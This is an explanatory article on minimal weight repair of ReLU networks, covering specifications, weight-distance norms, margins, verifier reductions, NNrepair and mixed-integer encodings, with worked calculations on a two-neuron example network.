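# Minimal weight repair of neural networks and the complexity of finding it

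## What is a minimal weight repair?

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it meets a requirement it currently violates. A minimal weight repair changes only the network's weights, the numbers set by training, and changes them as little as possible. The problem comes from neural network verification, a branch of formal methods that aims to prove facts about a network's outputs. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) defined it formally. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) and *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduced close variants.

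Sotoudeh and Thakur motivate the task with SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. It correctly labels 93.6% of the images in the ImageNet dataset, but only 18% of those in a harder dataset, Natural Adversarial Examples. It labels one photograph of a fox squirrel "sea lion" with 99% confidence. The owner of such a network may want to correct these mistakes without changing its other outputs.

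### ReLU networks

A ReLU network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products, usually along with a constant called the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output layer computes weighted sums in the same way but doesn't apply the ReLU. In a classifier, each output is the score of one label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

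Goldberger and colleagues work with a very small network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = −h₁ + h₂

The network has eight weights. On the input (3, 4), the first weighted sum is 3 − 8 = −5, so h₁ = 0. The second is 6 − 4 = 2, so h₂ = 2. The outputs are (−2, 2), so the network assigns label 2. Suppose the correct label is 1, which makes this misclassification the defect to repair.

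An input's activation pattern is the record of which hidden neurons are positive and which are zero on that input. For (3, 4), the first neuron is zero and the second is positive. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function of its input, but a different pattern gives a different linear function. Much of the difficulty of repair arises because changing the weights can move an input from one pattern to another.

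### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

A specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, build it from pairs of sets X and Y, where every input in X must produce an output in Y. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. In the small network, X contains only the point (3, 4), and Y contains all output pairs in which y₁ is at least y₂. The point (3, 4) is a counterexample.

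Running the network on an input checks only that input, so when X contains infinitely many inputs, no number of runs is enough. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) argues for formal proof on the grounds that a test covers one input vector and leaves the rest of the set unchecked. A verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the specification holds.

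A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the specification or returns a counterexample. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), methods claimed to be complete often translate the question into a problem for a general-purpose solver. This may be an SMT solver, which handles logical formulas built from arithmetic constraints, or a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Boetius and colleagues use "falsifier" for a program that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

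The condition "given enough time" is a serious one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field compares its tools. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets none if it runs out of time.

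### The repair problem

Write θ₀ for the list of all the original weights and biases, θ for a new list, and N_θ for the network that uses it. Given a specification Φ, the repair problem is:

minimise ‖θ − θ₀‖ subject to N_θ satisfies Φ

The repair does not change the number of layers, their sizes or the activation functions. Refaeli and Katz let Φ be any list of linear inequalities on the outputs for each faulty input. These inequalities can require label 1 to score highest, or they can set numerical bounds, such as requiring the first output to lie between 3 and 5.

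Whether a repair is minimal depends on which weights are allowed to change. Sotoudeh and Thakur distinguish a minimal repair, the smallest overall, from a minimal layer repair, the smallest that changes only one given layer. A minimal layer repair can be larger than a repair spread over several layers, so a claim of minimality is hard to interpret without knowing which weights the method held fixed.

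There may also be no repair. The small network has no biases, so doubling both inputs doubles every value inside it, whatever the weights are. The scores for (6, 8) are therefore always twice the scores for (3, 4). No choice of weights can satisfy a specification that requires a clear win for label 1 on (3, 4) and a clear win for label 2 on (6, 8).

### Three ways to measure the change

The weight distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ can be measured in several ways, and a repair that is small by one measure may be large by another. The L0 distance, often called a norm although it isn't one, counts the weights that changed. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest absolute change.

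Goldberger and colleagues illustrate the L1 and L∞ distances on the small network by changing six of its eight weights, two by 1 and four by 0.5. The L1 distance is 4 and the L∞ distance is 1; the L0 distance would be 6. This change does not repair the network, because the changed network outputs (−1, 1) on (3, 4), which is still label 2.

Moving one weight by 2 and moving two weights by 1 each have the same L1 norm, but the first change is smaller in L0 and the second is smaller in L∞. The choice of norm also matters on a larger network. Goldberger and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 150 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and gave it watermarks. These are secret inputs with odd labels that let an owner prove where a copy came from. They computed the smallest change to the output layer that would remove one watermark. For the watermark they plot, the L∞ solution shifted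 almost all of the layer's 1,500 weights, none by more than about 0.32, while the L1 solution changed a single weight by about 35.

L0, the number of parameters changed, suits someone who wants to read the repair afterwards. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), in which a language model edits flawed networks, reports repair size this way. The median repair changed 3 parameters, with a range of 1 to 53. L0 doesn't measure how large the changes are, though, and one repair in that paper involved weights of 50,000.

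### Ties and margins

Suppose only the weight from h₂ to y₁ in the same small network can change, from −1 to −1 + t, while the other seven weights stay fixed. On (3, 4) the outputs become (−2 + 2t, 2), so label 1 has the strictly higher score exactly when t is greater than 2. There is then no smallest repair, because t can be arbitrarily close to 2, but t = 2 produces the tie (2, 2).

One solution is to accept ties. Goldberger and colleagues require only y₁ ≥ y₂ in their example, and t = 2 satisfies that. But their definition of a classifier breaks ties arbitrarily, so a tie does not determine which label the repaired network will give. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered label. Under that rule t = 2 is a repair here, but only because the desired label is number 1.

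The more robust remedy is a margin, an amount by which the correct label's score must exceed every other score. Refaeli and Katz add a small positive margin μ for this reason and set it to 0.1 in their toy example. With the same margin here, the condition is −2 + 2t ≥ 2 + 0.1, and the smallest solution is t = 2.05, which gives outputs of (2.1, 2).

A network's outputs generally vary continuously with its weights, so with non-strict inequalities the set of acceptable weights contains its boundary. If any repair exists, there is therefore a closest one in L1 and a closest one in L∞. A minimal L0 repair exists even with strict inequalities, because L0 counts the changed weights, and any non-empty set of non-negative whole numbers has a least member.

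Margins also protect against rounding error. Ladner and colleagues report that a mathematically valid counterexample close to a decision boundary can evaluate slightly differently in a verifier and in the software that runs the network. The competition's organisers now keep a separate category for counterexamples whose outputs meet the constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A repair that produces an exact tie may likewise be mathematically correct but fail when the network runs, so the margin should be comfortably larger than the rounding error.

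Recent work still uses margins. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs Transformer language classifiers, with one margin for the inputs to be corrected and another for inputs whose labels should stay the same. It measures the weight change by its sum of squares. It also uses the first margin to calculate a distance around each corrected input, in the network's internal representation, within which the label cannot flip.

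### Some inputs or all inputs

A pointwise specification constrains the outputs on a finite list of inputs. A region specification constrains them on every input in a polytope, a region with flat faces such as a polygon or a box, and so usually on infinitely many inputs. Written with quantifiers, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all", the two repair questions are:

Pointwise: ∃θ such that N_θ is right on x₁, and on x₂, and so on up to xₙ.

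Region: ∃θ such that ∀x in the region, N_θ is right on x.

Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example where the difference matters. A digit classifier with 96.5% accuracy drops to 20% on images with added fog. An engineer could list some foggy images and demand the right label on each, which is a pointwise specification. Or the engineer could demand the right label at every point on the straight line from a clear image to its foggy version, which covers every intermediate amount of fog.

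The two kinds differ first in how much computation it takes to check a proposed repair. For a list of n inputs, running the network n times is enough. For a region, the check is itself a verification problem, as Boetius and colleagues point out. Wurm writes plain verification with the single quantifier ∀x, because the weights are given, and repair over a region with ∃θ∀x. The extra quantifier affects how hard the problem is in theory.

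In the small network, a repair that works at a point can fail in the region around it. The requirement at (3, 4), a margin of 0.1, can be extended to the square where 2.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.1 and 3.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4.1. The activation pattern is the same throughout the square. With t = 2.05, label 1's score exceeds label 2's by 0.05 × h₂, which is exactly 0.1 at (3, 4). At the corner (2.9, 4.1), h₂ is only 1.7 and the margin falls to 0.085, so this corner is a counterexample to the region specification. Increasing the same weight slightly more, to t ≈ 2.059, meets the specification on the whole square.

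### From a budget to a minimum

So far the problem has been to find the smallest repair, which is an optimisation problem. The decision version is to determine whether there is a repair within a given distance δ. Goldberger and colleagues state this version for a list of points, and Wurm states one for a region, where at most k parameters may change. Theorists prefer decision problems because complexity classes are mostly defined in terms of them. Verifiers also give yes-or-no answers, which is why they can be used in repair.

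A program that answers the decision version can also be used to approximate the minimum distance by binary search. Any known repair supplies an upper limit. In the example, t = 2.05 works, so the minimum lies between 0 and 2.05. We first ask whether a repair exists within the midpoint, 1.025. If so, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit, and if not, it becomes the new lower limit. Each question halves the interval, so after eleven questions its width is about 0.001. The search relies on every answer being correct. It never finds the exact value of an L1 or L∞ minimum, which is why Goldberger and colleagues claim minimality "up to some small tolerance". With an L0 budget it does find the exact minimum, because the size of a repair is the number of weights it changes, which in a network with eight weights is a whole number from one to eight for any repair that changes something.

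### Why look for a small change?

An alternative to repair is to add the inputs the network gets wrong to the training data and train again. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that training SqueezeNet takes days or weeks. The original data may also be private or lost, and retraining can change the network in arbitrary ways and introduce new errors. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples, is faster, but the network is more likely to lose what it learned from the larger set. If fine-tuning fails, it is also unclear whether a repair was impossible or the settings were poor.

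These are good reasons to edit the weights directly. They are weaker reasons to make the edit small, because a large edit computed by a solver also needs no retraining. For watermarks, the smallest distance is useful in itself because it measures how much alteration a watermark can survive. For repair, the case for a small edit rests on the hope, stated by Goldberger and colleagues, that a minimal change is less likely to disturb the network on inputs where its behaviour is already acceptable. The definition does not guarantee this, because the objective measures only the distance between weights and the specification does not constrain the network on inputs outside it. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) objects that a minimal deviation from the original weights need not maintain the original performance, so the hope is best treated as a hypothesis to be tested.

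## How can a verifier find the smallest change to one layer?

A verifier normally takes the weights as given and searches for an input that breaks the specification. When the specification is pointwise, the inputs are known and repair searches for weights instead. Goldberger and colleagues answer the decision version of this problem with an existing verifier. They build a second network whose inputs are the changes to the first network's weights, then use the verifier to check whether any input to the second network produces the desired output.

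It may seem simpler to treat every weight as unknown and hand the resulting formula to an SMT solver. Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that this quickly becomes infeasible, even for networks with very few neurons. The small network with eight weights shows the difficulty. Let a₁ and a₂ be the changes to the weights from x₁ and x₂ into h₁, let b₁ and b₂ be the changes to the weights into h₂, and let c₁ and c₂ be the changes to the weights from h₁ and h₂ into y₁. On the input (3, 4), the first output becomes

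y₁ = (1 + c₁) · ReLU(3a₁ + 4a₂ − 5) + (−1 + c₂) · ReLU(3b₁ + 4b₂ + 2)

Multiplying this out gives products of unknowns such as c₂b₁, and each further layer adds another factor, so the constraints are non-linear even within a single activation pattern. Goldberger and colleagues avoid this by changing only one layer. If c₁ and c₂ are zero, these products disappear and each remaining unknown is multiplied only by a fixed number.

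### Turning weight changes into inputs

For one faulty input, the reduction has five steps:

1. Choose the layer that may change, and run the original network on the faulty input up to the layer before it. No weight in this part changes, so the resulting values are fixed numbers.
2. Write each weight in the chosen layer as its old value plus an unknown change. A neuron's weighted sum is then its old sum plus the unknown changes, each multiplied by one of the fixed numbers.
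3. Build a new network that takes the unknown changes as its inputs. Its first layer uses the fixed numbers as weights and the old sums as biases. Its remaining layers are copies of the original ones.
4. Ask a complete verifier whether this network has an input, with every coordinate between −δ and δ, whose output meets the specification.
5. Repeat with a larger or smaller δ, using binary search.

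For the first layer of the small network, the new network is

h₁ = ReLU(3a₁ + 4a₂ − 5), h₂ = ReLU(3b₁ + 4b₂ + 2)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = −h₁ + h₂

The old input values 3 and 4 now act as weights, and the old sums −5 and 2 act as biases. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with four inputs. It is linear within each activation pattern, so verifiers for ReLU networks can handle it. The answer "satisfiable", which ordinarily means that the verifier has found a counterexample, here means that it has found a repair. The values it returns are the weight changes to make.

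The new network has one input for every weight in the chosen layer. In the watermarked digit classifier, that means 117,600 inputs for the first layer and 1,500 for the output layer. Only the ReLUs in the chosen layer and after it remain, so changing a later layer gives an easier query with fewer ReLUs.

### The first layer of the small network

Goldberger and colleagues give this query without a solution, so the first-layer distances here were calculated by hand. Since y₁ − y₂ = 2(h₁ − h₂), label 1 wins or ties when h₁ ≥ h₂. If no weight changes by more than δ, then 3a₁ + 4a₂ is at most 7δ and 3b₁ + 4b₂ is at least −7δ.

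Two hidden neurons have four possible activation patterns, and a verifier can treat each of them as a separate linear problem:

- If only h₂ is positive, label 2 wins, so this pattern contains no repair.
- If both neurons are zero, the outputs are (0, 0), which is a tie. The first neuron is already zero, and the second becomes zero when 3b₁ + 4b₂ ≤ −2. This is possible as soon as 7δ ≥ 2.
- If h₁ is positive, whether or not h₂ is, then 3a₁ + 4a₂ must exceed 5, so 7δ must exceed 5.

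With ties allowed, the smallest L∞ distance is therefore 2/7, or about 0.286, with b₁ = b₂ = −2/7. The L1 distance is smallest when the whole change is made to the weight from x₂, because x₂ is the larger input. Setting b₂ = −0.5 is enough, which gives an L1 distance of 0.5. Goldberger and colleagues leave out biases for simplicity, but a bias can be treated as the weight from an extra input fixed at 1. Allowing the bias to change too would lower the L∞ distance to 2/8.

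This is a poor repair because it makes both hidden neurons zero on (3, 4), so the tie-breaking rule decides the label. With a margin of 0.1, h₁ must exceed h₂ by at least 0.05, so the first neuron must become positive. This requires 7δ − 5 ≥ 0.05, which raises the smallest L∞ distance to 5.05/7, or about 0.721. Changes of this size are more than enough to bring h₂ down to zero, and the outputs are (0.05, −0.05). The smallest L1 distance is 1.7625, which can be achieved by changing only a₂.

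For a margin m, the smallest L∞ distance is (5 + m/2)/7, which approaches 5/7 as m approaches zero. Allowing ties reduces the distance to 2/7 because a different activation pattern becomes acceptable. Minimal distances computed with ties allowed can therefore be much smaller than the change needed to give the correct label a strictly higher score.

In a binary search with the 0.1 margin, the verifier finds a repair for δ = 1, none for 0.5, one for 0.75, and none for 0.625, 0.6875 or 0.71875. It then finds one for 0.734375, so after seven queries the minimum lies between 0.71875 and 0.734375.

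### What an "unsatisfiable" answer proves

The answer for δ = 0.71875 proves that none of the infinitely many changes to the first layer that move each weight by at most 0.71875 gives label 1 the required margin on (3, 4). The difference between the size of the smallest repair found and the largest δ with an "unsatisfiable" answer limits how far from minimal that repair can be. If the verifier runs out of time on a query, the search can't narrow the interval at that point, and the claim of minimality is weaker.

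In their work on watermarks, Goldberger and colleagues call this kind of guarantee δ-resilience. A set of inputs is δ-resilient if every network within distance δ of the original gives each input the same label as the original does. To test one input, the verifier searches within distance δ for a change that makes another label win. With ten labels this takes nine queries, one for each rival label, and the input is resilient if all nine are unsatisfiable. A set is only as resilient as its least resilient input, so the verifier can test each input separately.

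Their definition covers changes anywhere in the network, but the query covers only one layer, so it certifies a change as minimal only among changes to that layer. In the small network with a margin of 0.1, changing only the first layer requires an L∞ distance of about 0.7214. If the output weights can also change, about 0.7184 is enough, because larger output weights amplify h₁. Refaeli and Katz addressed changes to several layers a year later.

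The certificate also assumes that weights can take any real value. Wurm points out that repair tools search over continuous weights and round afterwards, and that rounding changes the problem. In the example, rounding 5.05/7 to 0.72 gives h₁ = 0.04 and a margin of 0.08, so the rounded network no longer meets the specification. The lower bound still holds after rounding, since rounded weights are real numbers too, but the repair needs to be checked again.

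### Several faulty inputs

To correct the network's outputs for several inputs at once, Goldberger and colleagues make one copy of the new network for each input. All the copies receive the same weight changes, and the verifier has to find changes that satisfy the specification in every copy. The same construction can preserve the labels of inputs that the network already labels correctly.

Suppose that the small network should also keep label 2 on the input (2, 1), again with a margin of 0.1. The second copy has the hidden values

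h₁ = ReLU(2a₁ + a₂), h₂ = ReLU(2b₁ + b₂ + 3)

Every minimal L∞ repair of (3, 4) sets a₁ and a₂ to 5.05/7, but b₁ and b₂ can take any values within the budget that satisfy 3b₁ + 4b₂ ≤ −2. One choice is b₁ = b₂ = −2/7. On (2, 1) this gives h₁ ≈ 2.164 and h₂ ≈ 2.143, so the network outputs label 1, which is a new error. Another choice is b₁ = 0 and b₂ = −0.5, which gives h₂ = 2.5 and preserves label 2. Without the second copy, a solver could return either repair, since both have the same L∞ distance. Adding the copy excludes some minimal repairs, including the first, without increasing the minimum distance.

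*PRUNE* (2025), which repairs networks by adding a patch to them, describes the method of Goldberger and colleagues as limited to a single point. The copies remove that limit, at least in theory. *PRUNE* also objects that the method does not handle polytopes effectively. This limitation is more serious because a polytope contains infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of copies can cover directly.

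Making one copy per input greatly enlarges the problem. If a layer of 150 neurons may change and 100 inputs need correcting, the verifier must handle 15,000 ReLUs in that layer alone. Verification is NP-complete, and Goldberger and colleagues warn that its difficulty grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### The output layer as a linear program

The output layer has no ReLU after it. If only this layer changes, the hidden values stay fixed and each output is a linear function of the weight changes. Finding the smallest change is then a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and the constraints are all linear. Solvers can handle linear programs in polynomial time.

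On (3, 4) the hidden values are (0, 2). Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the weights from h₁ and h₂ into y₂. With ties allowed, Goldberger and colleagues' program for the L∞ distance is:

minimise M

subject to

−M ≤ c₁ ≤ M, −M ≤ c₂ ≤ M, −M ≤ d₁ ≤ M, −M ≤ d₂ ≤ M

y₁ = 0 · (1 + c₁) + 2 · (−1 + c₂)

y₂ = 0 · (−1 + d₁) + 2 · (1 + d₂)

y₁ ≥ y₂

M is at least as large as every change, so minimising it minimises the largest change. The last constraint simplifies to c₂ − d₂ ≥ 2. Neither change can exceed M in size, so M must be at least 1, and c₂ = 1 with d₂ = −1 achieves this minimum. With a margin of 0.1, the constraint becomes c₂ − d₂ ≥ 2.05 and the minimum rises to 1.025. Each additional faulty input adds one inequality per rival label and no ReLUs, so this case scales much better than repairing a hidden layer.

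Goldberger and colleagues say that the L1 distance cannot be handled in this way, because the absolute values prevent a linear encoding. That is too pessimistic. A standard technique is to write each change as the difference of two non-negative variables, such as c₂ = c₂⁺ − c₂⁻, and to minimise the sum of all of them:

minimise c₁⁺ + c₁⁻ + c₂⁺ + c₂⁻ + d₁⁺ + d₁⁻ + d₂⁺ + d₂⁻

subject to (c₂⁺ − c₂⁻) − (d₂⁺ − d₂⁻) ≥ 2, with all eight variables ≥ 0

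The variables c₂⁺ and c₂⁻ are never both positive at a minimum, because subtracting the smaller from both would leave c₂ unchanged and reduce the sum. The sum c₂⁺ + c₂⁻ therefore equals |c₂|, and the same holds for the other changes. The minimum here is 2, or 2.05 with the margin. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise use auxiliary variables to minimise either norm with a linear program.

This encoding requires a fixed target label for each input. If any new label is acceptable, as in the watermark experiment, the acceptable weights form a union of regions, one for each possible new label. With ten labels, a single input then needs nine linear programs, and n inputs can need 9ⁿ. This affects L∞ and L1 equally. Goldberger and colleagues removed all 100 watermarks at once under L∞ with a linear programming solver, but under L1 they used a slower verifier and stopped at five. Much of that difference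 may come from the encoding they chose for L1.

The table lists the smallest changes that repair the small network on (3, 4). Goldberger and colleagues report the L∞ distance of 1 for the output layer, and the other values are hand calculations.

| Layer changed | Requirement | Smallest L∞ distance | Smallest L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | y₁ ≥ y₂ | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 0.5 |
| First | y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1 | 5.05/7 ≈ 0.721 | 1.7625 |
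| Output | y₁ ≥ y₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Output | y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1 | 1.025 | 2.05 |

The first layer needs the smaller change in every case. Goldberger and colleagues, however, changed only the output layer in both of their test cases, the watermarked digit classifier and a network for aircraft collision avoidance. They used Marabou, an SMT-based verifier for neural networks, and Gurobi, a linear programming solver. A smaller repair might exist in an earlier layer, so the distances they report for watermarks are upper limits on the resilience of the whole network. Their experiments also don't show how large a hidden layer the general reduction can handle.

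### NNrepair: solving for a few suspicious weights

In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) also use a constraint solver to change one layer, but they first narrow down which weights may change. They test the method on image classifiers with three kinds of defect: ordinary mistakes, vulnerability to small adversarial changes in the image, and backdoors. In their experiments, poisoned training data creates a backdoor that makes the network label any digit "7" when there is a white square in the corner of the image.

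The simpler version of NNrepair changes the output layer and works on one class at a time. For each weight leading to that class's output, it measures how much more the weight contributes on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. It then adds an unknown change to the five highest-ranking weights and gives the SMT solver z3 inequalities that require the right label on five misclassified and five correctly classified images. Usman and colleagues found that with more weights or more images, the solver often found no solution.

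The other version changes a hidden layer, where later layers would normally complicate the constraints. NNrepair avoids this by using activation patterns in place of labels. A decision tree learns which combinations of positive and zero neurons usually accompany a correct prediction of each class. The solver then looks for weight changes that give the failing images the pattern for their correct class. Each constraint only fixes whether a weighted sum is positive, so it is linear in the weight changes and does not involve later layers.

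Neither version guarantees a minimal repair. Usman and colleagues add constraints that keep the changes small, but they do not minimise them. Their worked example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. They correct the input (1.5, 2) by changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9, which makes a hidden neuron zero and restores the pattern for the correct class. A change of about −0.318 would have been enough. Correcting the label is a weaker requirement than restoring the pattern, and can take a much smaller change. Before the repair, both output scores are 12.6875 and the tie goes to the wrong class, so any reduction in that weight would give the correct class the higher score.

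The solver produces one modified network, called an expert, for each class. NNrepair can then merge the experts' weight changes into a single network, or run several experts and choose between their answers. The second option produces a collection of networks, which has no defined weight distance from the original. It can also be slow: for one digit classifier, hidden-layer experts made predictions 7.8 times slower on average, while output-layer experts added only about 4% to the running time.

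The results depend heavily on the defect. On a digit classifier with a backdoor, output-layer repair raised accuracy on poisoned test images from 10.38% to 55.94%, but accuracy on clean images fell by 3.11 percentage points. Merging the experts into one network worked about equally well. On adversarial digit images, accuracy rose from 28.37% to 38.77%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3.14 points. On a 15-layer network with 890,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, the best gain on poisoned images was 3.77 points. Ordinary accuracy never rose by more than 0.20 points on any network. z3 solved the constraints for each expert within a minute, but generating them took 15 to 60 minutes.

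These are statistical results on test sets, and Usman and colleagues state that the method provides no formal guarantees. The solver ensures that an output-layer expert correctly classifies the images used to build it, but the combined classifier may still misclassify them because it does not have to satisfy any one expert's constraints. NNrepair was tested on larger networks than the method of Goldberger and colleagues, and on hidden layers as well, but it does not determine how small a repair could be.

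### Successors from 2025 and 2026

NNrepair takes its activation patterns from data, so an input can match the pattern for a class and still receive another label. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes an updated version of the tool that extracts these patterns. The tool can now call Marabou to try to prove that every input matching a pattern receives the expected label. For a small digit classifier, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5, within bounds set by the 4,332 training images that the rule covers. That rule uses numerical thresholds on neuron values, whereas NNrepair uses rules based only on which neurons are positive. For a rule of the latter kind, Marabou ruled out six of the nine rival labels and ran out of time on the other three. The paper reports no new repair experiments, and a proof about the original network might not hold after its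 weights change.

In WARP, Hsu and colleagues change the layer just before a Transformer's classification layer, so a non-linear activation lies between the changed weights and the output. They replace the activation's effect with a linear approximation around the original weights and find the smallest change with a quadratic program. This change is minimal for the approximated problem, but a smaller one could work in the real network where the approximation is inaccurate. This is a weaker guarantee than an "unsatisfiable" answer from a complete verifier.

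If the input is not fixed, the hidden values vary too, so unknown weight changes again multiply unknown hidden values, even though only one layer changes. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) handles this with linear programming duality, which replaces a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem that has the same optimal value.

The small network gives a simple example. Suppose only the weight from h₂ to y₁ changes, by t, and label 1 must win by 0.1 for every h₂ between 1.7 and 2.3. This requires (t − 2)h₂ ≥ 0.1 throughout that range. For a given t, the smallest value of (t − 2)h₂ equals the largest value of 1.7λ₁ − 2.3λ₂ over non-negative λ₁ and λ₂ with λ₁ − λ₂ = t − 2. It is therefore enough to find t, λ₁ and λ₂ that satisfy

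λ₁ − λ₂ = t − 2, 1.7λ₁ − 2.3λ₂ ≥ 0.1, λ₁ ≥ 0, λ₂ ≥ 0

The constraints no longer contain the varying hidden value, and they are all linear. The smallest solution is t = 2 + 0.1/1.7 ≈ 2.059, the same change that repairs the square around (3, 4).

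## What do mixed-integer programs add?

A verifier only determines whether a repair exists within a given distance, so finding the smallest repair takes repeated queries. A mixed-integer program can express the minimisation directly, in the same setting of one changeable layer and a finite list of inputs. The program describes each ReLU with linear inequalities and a binary variable, and a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi searches for the best solution.

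### Encoding a ReLU

Let z be a neuron's weighted sum and h = max(0, z) its value. Suppose z always lies between two known numbers, L < 0 and U > 0. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, gives the standard encoding, with a binary variable s for whether the neuron is active:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·s, h ≤ z − L(1 − s)

If s = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. With h ≥ z, this forces h = z, so h ≥ 0 allows only z ≥ 0. If s = 0, the third inequality forces h = 0, so h ≥ z allows only z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining inequality excludes nothing, because z lies between L and U. This is the "big-M" encoding, named after the large constant, often written M, that switches an inequality off. Here the constants are −L and U.

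### Why loose bounds are costly

Solvers usually handle the binary variables by branch and bound. They first let each s take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program called the relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution of the original problem and some extra ones, so its minimum can't be higher than the true minimum. If some s comes out fractional, the solver makes two copies of the problem, one with s = 0 and one with s = 1, and solves the relaxation of each. It drops a copy if the minimum of its relaxation is no lower than the value of the best solution found so far.

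The extra solutions let h exceed max(0, z), up to a limit of U(z − L)/(U − L). In the small network, the first neuron's weighted sum on (3, 4) is −5, so its true value is 0. The relaxation allows values up to 1 if the bounds are −12 and 2, and up to 47.5 if they are −100 and 100.

This directly affects repair. Take the first layer of the small network, with a margin of 0.1 on (3, 4), and let M now stand for the largest absolute weight change. The program is:

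minimise M

subject to

−M ≤ a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ ≤ M

z₁ = 3a₁ + 4a₂ − 5, z₂ = 3b₁ + 4b₂ + 2

h₁ and h₂ satisfy the big-M inequalities for z₁ and z₂

h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.05

Any known repair gives valid bounds, because a better repair cannot have a larger M. If M ≤ 1, then z₁ lies between −12 and 2. The table gives hand-calculated lower bounds for the relaxation before any branching. The true minimum is about 0.721.

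| Source of the bounds | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Lower bound on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess | −100 to 100 | −100 to 100 | 0 |
| A known repair with M = 1 | −12 to 2 | −5 to 9 | 0.131 |
| A known repair with M = 0.75 | −10.25 to 0.25 | −3.25 to 7.25 | 0.269 |

With the guessed bounds, the relaxation treats the unrepaired network as already correct. Branching on s₁ finds the exact minimum here, because s₁ = 0 allows no repair and the minimum with s₁ = 1 is 5.05/7. A solver can't branch on every neuron when there are thousands, so its running time depends largely on the quality of the bounds.

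Good bounds can also remove a neuron's binary variable by showing that the neuron is always active or always inactive. Tsay calls such a neuron stable. If M ≤ 0.71, the upper bound on z₁ is −0.03, so the bounds alone prove that the first neuron is always zero and that no repair with the required margin exists.

The fastest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. It ignores that neurons depend on the same inputs, so its overestimates grow with depth. Solving a separate optimisation problem for each neuron gives tighter bounds but takes much longer. Tsay instead adds penalties during training that favour networks with tight bounds and few unstable neurons, and reports solving times up to four orders of magnitude shorter than without them. Those experiments optimise over the inputs of a fixed network, whereas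 the bounds in repair depend on the allowed weight changes, so the gain may not carry over.

### One binary variable per neuron and sample

Each sample has its own activation pattern, so every hidden neuron in or after the changed layer needs one binary variable per sample. For the small network with the samples (3, 4) and (2, 1), repairing the first layer takes four weight changes and four binary variables, which allow 16 combinations of patterns.

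Repairing an earlier layer requires more binary variables. For a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each and a repair set of 150 samples, repairing the third hidden layer involves 1,056 weights and biases and 4,800 binary variables. The second hidden layer requires 9,600 binary variables and the first requires 14,400, while the output layer requires none. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* states that the number of integer variables grows exponentially with the layer number, but in its own formulation that number is only the number of neurons times the number of samples, and the exponential growth is in the possible combinations of their values.

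Binary variables can also encode a choice between requirements. In the watermark experiment, any new label was acceptable, so n inputs could require 9ⁿ linear programs, one for each combination of new labels. A mixed-integer program can instead give each input nine binary variables, one for each other label, and require at least one of them to equal 1. For 100 watermarks, this adds 900 variables to a single program. Solving it can still take exponential time in the worst case, but the solver can discard many label combinations at once.

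### Choosing the objective and counting changed weights

An optimiser accepts any linear objective, and many also accept convex quadratic ones. It can minimise the L1 or L∞ distance, the error on a set of training samples, or a weighted sum of these. Adding a term to the objective helps when many repairs have the same weight distance. In the small network, one minimal L∞ repair of (3, 4) changed the label of (2, 1) and another preserved it. A term that penalises changes in the outputs would make the optimiser select the second.

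The L0 distance needs one more binary variable vᵢ for each weight. If Δᵢ is the change to weight i and no change may exceed B in size, the constraint is

−B·vᵢ ≤ Δᵢ ≤ B·vᵢ

When the binary variable vᵢ is 0, weight i cannot change, so minimising the sum of the vᵢ minimises the number of changed weights. One binary variable can also control a group of weights. *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (Ataei, Hasaj and colleagues, 2025) uses one to set all of a layer's weights to zero. If each variable instead controlled whether the weights in a neuron or layer could change, minimising the sum of the variables would minimise the number of neurons or layers that a repair changes.

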